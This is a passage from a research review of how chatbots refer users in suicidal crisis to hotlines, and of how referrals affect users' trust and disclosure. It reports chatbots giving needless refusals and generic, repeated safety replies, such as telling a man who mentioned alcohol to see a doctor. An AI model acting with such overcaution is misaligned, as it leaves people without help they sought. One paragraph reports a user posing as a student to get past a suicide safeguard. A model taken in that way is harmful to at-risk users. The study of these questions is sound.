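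The evidence for those refinements is modest. Better wording might lead a few more people in a hundred to use a service, or it might make no difference. Asking a question, offering a text line and putting a direct link where the user has to make a choice all look more promising than rewriting the message, but nobody has tested them separately. Chatbots should be well suited to asking questions, and more than half of Koko's reluctant users said they just wanted to chat. Zuromski and colleagues found no research on whether young people use the resources that chatbots recommend.

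New York's and California's laws now make it hard to directly test the effect of showing a referral, because a company can't lawfully withhold one from a random half of users who express suicidal thoughts. It could instead compare users whose risk scores fall just above the detector's threshold, who see the referral banner, with users just below it, who don't. The two groups should otherwise be nearly alike, so if calls to crisis lines jump at the threshold, the banner probably caused the increase.

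Testing different kinds of referral is easier because every user would still receive one. To detect a rise from 2% to 3% in the share of people who call, a company would need about 3,800 people in each of two groups. The detector in the earlier example would flag that many in three days among a million weekly users, or in under six weeks if the company counted only those truly at risk.

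## Interviews and surveys: how referrals affect users' trust

The trials of referrals measured whether people clicked or called, but not whether a referral changed how willing they were to be honest the next time they were in danger. A detector can only use what users write, so a referral that damages their trust could cause missed cases later. Most of the evidence on trust comes from interviews and surveys, which describe users' reactions in detail but can't establish what caused them.

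### Why people tell a chatbot

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on written accounts from 53 US adults, each describing one memorable occasion when they used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. The researchers recruited them in May and June 2025 through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a nonprofit. A crisis meant distress that overwhelmed a person's usual ways of coping, and only four participants described active suicidal ideation. The researchers also interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates.

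Respondents often chose a chatbot because they feared another person's reaction. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* found similar motives among 202 US adults with recent mental health concerns, about half of whom had had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

| Reason for choosing a chatbot | Ajmani and colleagues | *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* |
|---|---|---|
| Not wanting to burden someone | 26% | 62% |
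| Fear of being judged | 33% | 53% |
| Lack of access to help | 32% | 31% (too expensive); 29% (not soon enough) |
| Fear of what might happen after telling a professional | Not reported | 21% |

The second survey let people select several reasons from a list, while Ajmani and colleagues categorized written answers, which probably explains some of the differences.

Many of these people already had professional care. In the larger survey, 71% were in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both. *A Conditional Companion* (Purohit and Heuer, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people in the UK who had used chatbots for support with diagnosed conditions such as depression and anxiety. One man had withheld information from his therapist but felt able to tell ChatGPT because it wouldn't judge him. Advising him to see a therapist would not have addressed why he withheld information from the one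 he already had.

Young people also confide in chatbots, and their parents may not know. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. They found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of that group, 91.7% found the advice somewhat or very helpful, and 63.3% had told nobody that they used a chatbot this way.

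Some of the 63.3% may still have told someone about their distress. Young people who had recently discussed their mental health with a physician were more likely than others to have used a chatbot. The survey took place in November 2025, the month New York's duty began, so it is better evidence of how things stood at the start than of any effect of the law.

The general public is more skeptical than these young users. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center poll of 3,488 US adults, covered in Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026), 36% said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for depression, while 17% said they do more to help. The two surveys asked different people different questions. Users who found a chatbot unhelpful may have stopped using it, and many people in the Pew sample may never have tried one for this purpose.

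People who would tell a chatbot that they feel suicidal may also be willing to tell a person. *AI or Human Support for Suicide Prevention* asked people with depressive symptoms what they would use if they felt suicidal. Of the 19.5% who would use an AI chat service, four in five would also use a chat service staffed by people, but 74.8% of all respondents would use neither. In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked 58 people with depression or anxiety about their intentions to seek help from chatbots, friends and family, professionals and anonymous online sources, and compared the answers. Questions about intentions can show where people expect to turn first, but not how a referral would affect what they say next.

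### When a referral feels like care

Tang, Qian and colleagues surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals in August 2025, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals (*Beyond the Single Turn*, 2026). They defined refusal broadly to include replies that changed the subject or sent the user elsewhere for help. Users' reactions depended on what they had expected from the chatbot, why it refused, how it worded the refusal, what help it offered and what happened afterward.

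One man had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend after reading news articles and hearing other people's stories about it. When it refused to continue, he felt he was losing a friend. Both users and professionals wanted chatbots to explain their limits before people came to depend on them. Early explanations may matter even more for companion chatbots, because their users form the kind of relationship that a sudden refusal disrupts.

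Another user mentioned that alcohol made him more tired than it had when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He already knew he could see a doctor and found the advice infantilizing. He also began to wonder what the company would do with what he had said.

His case involved medical advice rather than suicide, but a needless crisis referral could have a similar effect. If the woman who wrote that she didn't want to be here much longer was talking about the city, a hotline number might make her feel watched as well as misunderstood. Users in the study suggested that chatbots first ask what people mean.

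A referral is also more useful when it leads to help the person can reach and accept. The man who felt he was losing a friend lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis center, and he later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help. One of Purohit and Heuer's participants said that ChatGPT's advice to call her doctor when she felt very low was "actually very helpful". But a disabled woman in the US study saw 988 as a threat to her privacy, because it had once checked her location and she feared a police visit. She also found suggestions to take a walk outside insensitive to her disability.

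Users also care whether the chatbot keeps talking with them. One clinician told Tang and colleagues that giving only a crisis number could make people feel that "the AI is hanging up on them". The clinician suggested asking whether the user would be more likely to use 988 or a text line, which offers a choice while still providing both numbers. The disabled woman proposed a "listening mode" in which the chatbot would say less but let her continue.

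Gentle wording can create a different problem by hiding what the chatbot is doing. The same woman felt ashamed when a chatbot refused her outright, but she came to prefer that to a subtle change of subject because she could tell what had happened. A clearly labeled banner might avoid both the shame and the confusion if the chatbot kept replying normally beneath it. Stock safety phrases in an otherwise personal reply could leave users unsure when they were reading a real answer.

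Users' opinions of a referral may also improve with time. Tang and colleagues asked people to rate the expected effects of example refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, with 4 as neutral. Ratings averaged 3.49 for short-term effects and 4.07 for long-term effects. But only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal themselves, and the examples came largely from complaints in news stories and on Reddit.

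Most of the professionals interviewed still favored referring people in crisis to human care. One reasoned that nobody could predict how a user would interpret any other reply from an AI. This caution makes sense for clinicians, who have a duty to avoid harm, but the interviews suggest that a referral can also do harm. Referrals were best received when the chatbot both listened and provided a resource.

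### The chatbot as a bridge to other people

None of the 53 people in Ajmani and colleagues' study reported contacting a helpline after the conversation they described, even when the chatbot had repeatedly recommended one. One person, frustrated that the chatbot mostly told them to call a helpline, went to sleep without calling. But 60% reported taking another helpful step. They used a coping skill (22%), sought professional care (20%), or talked to a friend, relative or other peer (18%). One person described the chatbot as a bridge that kept them going until they could call their therapist in the morning.

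Ajmani and colleagues conclude that chatbots should tell people where to call and also help them prepare to contact someone. They draw on the stages of change model, a psychological theory that describes how people consider a change, prepare for it and then act. Someone who turns to a chatbot has accepted that they need help but may not be ready to ask another person for it. The chatbot could help them choose whom to contact, work out what to say and practice saying it. In the earlier example, it might ask the woman whether she could talk to anyone tomorrow. She could then decide to call her sister, without the company contacting the sister.

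The study is stronger evidence that people avoid helplines than that this approach would work. None of the 53 used a helpline, but even if all of them had received a referral, the true rate of use could still be as high as about 6%. The US search ad led to a call only 0.61% of the times it was shown, so an equally effective chatbot referral would probably have produced no calls in such a small group. The study also had no comparison group, so the 60% who took a helpful step might have done so without the chatbot.

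*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* gives the idea some further support. People whose chatbots more often suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of reporting that they had contacted someone they trusted. Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable relationship with contacting a professional. However, the suggestions may not have led people to make contact, since a chatbot may be more likely to suggest calling a friend when a user has already mentioned a supportive one.

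Friends and relatives aren't always safe to turn to. In 40% of the accounts that Ajmani and colleagues collected, a painful event involving another person had led to the crisis. One respondent's only source of support was the boyfriend she was having problems with. A chatbot would therefore need to ask who feels safe, which takes time and requires users to reveal more private information. Ajmani and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may be unsuitable when someone needs immediate help. A chatbot could still use it alongside the crisis number that New York and California require.

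### What people at higher risk prefer

The 202 people in the larger survey ranked six possible replies to a user who said they were thinking about killing themselves. On average, they ranked acknowledging the user and then showing standard crisis resources highest, above showing the resources immediately. They were divided on connecting the user to a person at once, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

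The researchers turned these rankings into a score:

Preference for referral = (average rank of three conversational replies) − (average rank of three standard referral or handoff replies)

The score can range from −3 to +3, and a positive score means that someone preferred the referrals and handoffs, because first place counts as 1. It averaged +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with such thoughts, and +0.07 among those with at least two markers of risk.

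A score near zero means that, on average, people at the highest risk ranked the two groups of replies about equally. It doesn't show that they rejected referrals. The conversational group also included a reply that asked safety questions and then offered tailored resources, and one that stayed with the user while offering options. Someone with a low score may have wanted a better referral rather than none.

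Their histories may also explain the pattern, since people who have had suicidal thoughts are more likely to have tried the standard resources already or to have a specific reason to avoid them. One participant feared going to the hospital because nobody else could care for a husband with Alzheimer's disease. A phone number doesn't address that fear, but a chatbot could ask about it and explain what a call usually involves. The chatbots Nepal and colleagues tested rarely asked.

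Participants rarely objected to referrals themselves. Chatbots had suggested professional or crisis support to most of them, and most of that group thought chatbots should do so. Participants were much less tolerant of generic or repetitive replies. Of those who had received such replies, 64% said chatbots should not respond that way, and people who received them more often also reported more negative outcomes. A company that answers every sign of distress with the same paragraph could therefore make users dislike referrals they would otherwise welcome.

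### Whether referrals teach users to hide risk

Critics of over-triggering argue that users who receive needless referrals will learn to avoid the words that cause them. If so, the company's detector could appear to improve while the product helped fewer people. The share of at-risk users it finds depends on both their honesty and its accuracy:

Share of at-risk users found = (share who disclose) × (sensitivity)

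Suppose 60% of users at risk tell the chatbot about their risk and the detector flags 90% of those users, so the company finds 54% of all users at risk. It then lowers its threshold, as in the earlier example, and sensitivity rises to 95%. If the extra false alarms cause disclosure to fall from 60% to 55%, the company finds only about 52%. A drop in disclosure of just over three percentage points is enough to cancel the gain. The company might not notice, because it tests sensitivity on messages in which people express risk.

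Nobody knows whether disclosure falls in this way. The best evidence that it might fall comes from third-party notification. A clinician told Tang and colleagues that clients often become upset when the clinician has to act on a suicidal intention, and may say nothing in future so that nobody calls the police again. A therapist may be able to repair the relationship over the following weeks, but the clinician thought an AI might not. Therapists in the surveys also said that a duty to warn made patients more guarded.

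A hotline banner gives users less reason to hide their thoughts, because it doesn't share what they said with anyone else. Users in these studies described frustration, shame and anger, and one described switching from ChatGPT to Gemini. None of their published accounts clearly describes someone concealing suicidal thoughts from a chatbot because it had shown a crisis number. But users may not know that a banner doesn't share their messages, and even a referral to a doctor made the man who mentioned alcohol worry about surveillance.

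Users also hide risk to get dangerous information. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn, who told a chatbot that he was a student doing research and was not suicidal, although he was having suicidal thoughts. He was trying to get past a safeguard, not to avoid a hotline message, so removing referrals wouldn't solve the problem. Dropping the safeguard wouldn't either. A detector would have to treat such a denial as weak evidence of safety.

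Many people conceal suicidal thoughts even when no chatbot is involved. *Characteristics of Suicidal Patients Who Engaged in Suicide-Related Internet Use*, a UK survey, cites a meta-analysis in which only 44% of mental health patients with suicidal thoughts or behavior had told someone. A user's silence after a referral therefore doesn't by itself show that the referral caused it.

The evidence that referrals build trust is also incomplete. Some users felt cared for, and most people in the larger survey wanted chatbots to suggest professional help, but people can approve of a referral without trusting the chatbot more after receiving one. The survey participants rated honesty about a chatbot's limits (4.46 out of 5) and privacy (4.34) as more important than emotional warmth (3.99). *Why Some Seek AI, Others Seek Therapists* (2025) also found that privacy concerns limited the use of AI for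 mental health among both students and other adults. A company might therefore preserve more trust by stating plainly who will see a conversation than by making the hotline message sound kinder.

Users seem more likely to conceal a crisis when a chatbot notifies someone else than when it refers them to help, and more likely when referrals are repeated and generic than when a single referral fits what they said. This judgment rests mainly on a few interviews and on reasoning about users' incentives, so a good experiment could overturn it.

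### Who takes part, and what they can predict

People who volunteer for these studies may differ from other users in ways that affect the results. In the UK survey of patients' internet use, 84% had told someone about their suicidal thoughts, almost twice the rate in the meta-analysis. The researchers suggest that people willing to disclose such thoughts in a survey are also more willing to tell others. Similarly, someone who hides suicidal thoughts from chatbots may be unlikely to discuss them with a researcher.

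Recruitment can distort the results in either direction. People who stopped using chatbots after a bad referral are less likely to join a study of chatbot users, which would make referrals look less harmful than they are. But Tang and colleagues asked specifically about refusals, so their study may have attracted people with complaints. The three interview and testimonial studies included only adults, so they provide little evidence about the teenagers whom many of the newer laws aim to protect.

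People may also be poor judges of what they would do in a crisis. Several of Purohit and Heuer's participants said they would want a human if they became suicidal or felt despair. Yet Ajmani and colleagues easily found people who had turned to a chatbot in a crisis, including a few who were actively suicidal. Both groups may have been sincere, since it is easier to plan to call someone while calm than to make the call during a crisis.

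### Experiments that could settle the question

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned chatbot users to a scripted hotline message, a warmer referral or no referral, then measured their trust or later disclosures. Judd and colleagues suggest that people could feel dismissed and be discouraged from seeking help when a chatbot withdraws, but they didn't study users' reactions. The Koko and Dutch trials didn't measure trust either.

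A company could test the wording of its referrals by randomly showing flagged users either a standard referral or one that also acknowledged what they had said and asked what they wanted to do. A few weeks later, researchers could invite both groups to complete a confidential questionnaire. They could compare the answers with what users had told the chatbot since the referral to estimate how many people in each group had hidden suicidal thoughts from the chatbot.

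Researchers would have to use the questionnaire to ask users why they left or stayed, not just count how many came back. Someone may stop using a chatbot because it dismissed them or because they found a therapist, and someone who returns every night may be getting better or becoming dependent.

Testing the effect of third-party notification is harder because a company shouldn't mislead users about who might learn what they say. It could explain its real policy to everyone but randomly vary how prominently it reminds them before a sensitive conversation. If people who saw the prominent reminder disclosed less to the chatbot but reported as many suicidal thoughts in the questionnaire as everyone else, the prospect of notification would probably be why they disclosed less.

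Either experiment would need far more participants than the existing interview studies had. To detect a fall in disclosure from 60% to 55%, researchers would need about 1,500 at-risk users in each group. The three interview and testimonial studies together included about a hundred chatbot users, most of whom were not suicidal at the time they described.
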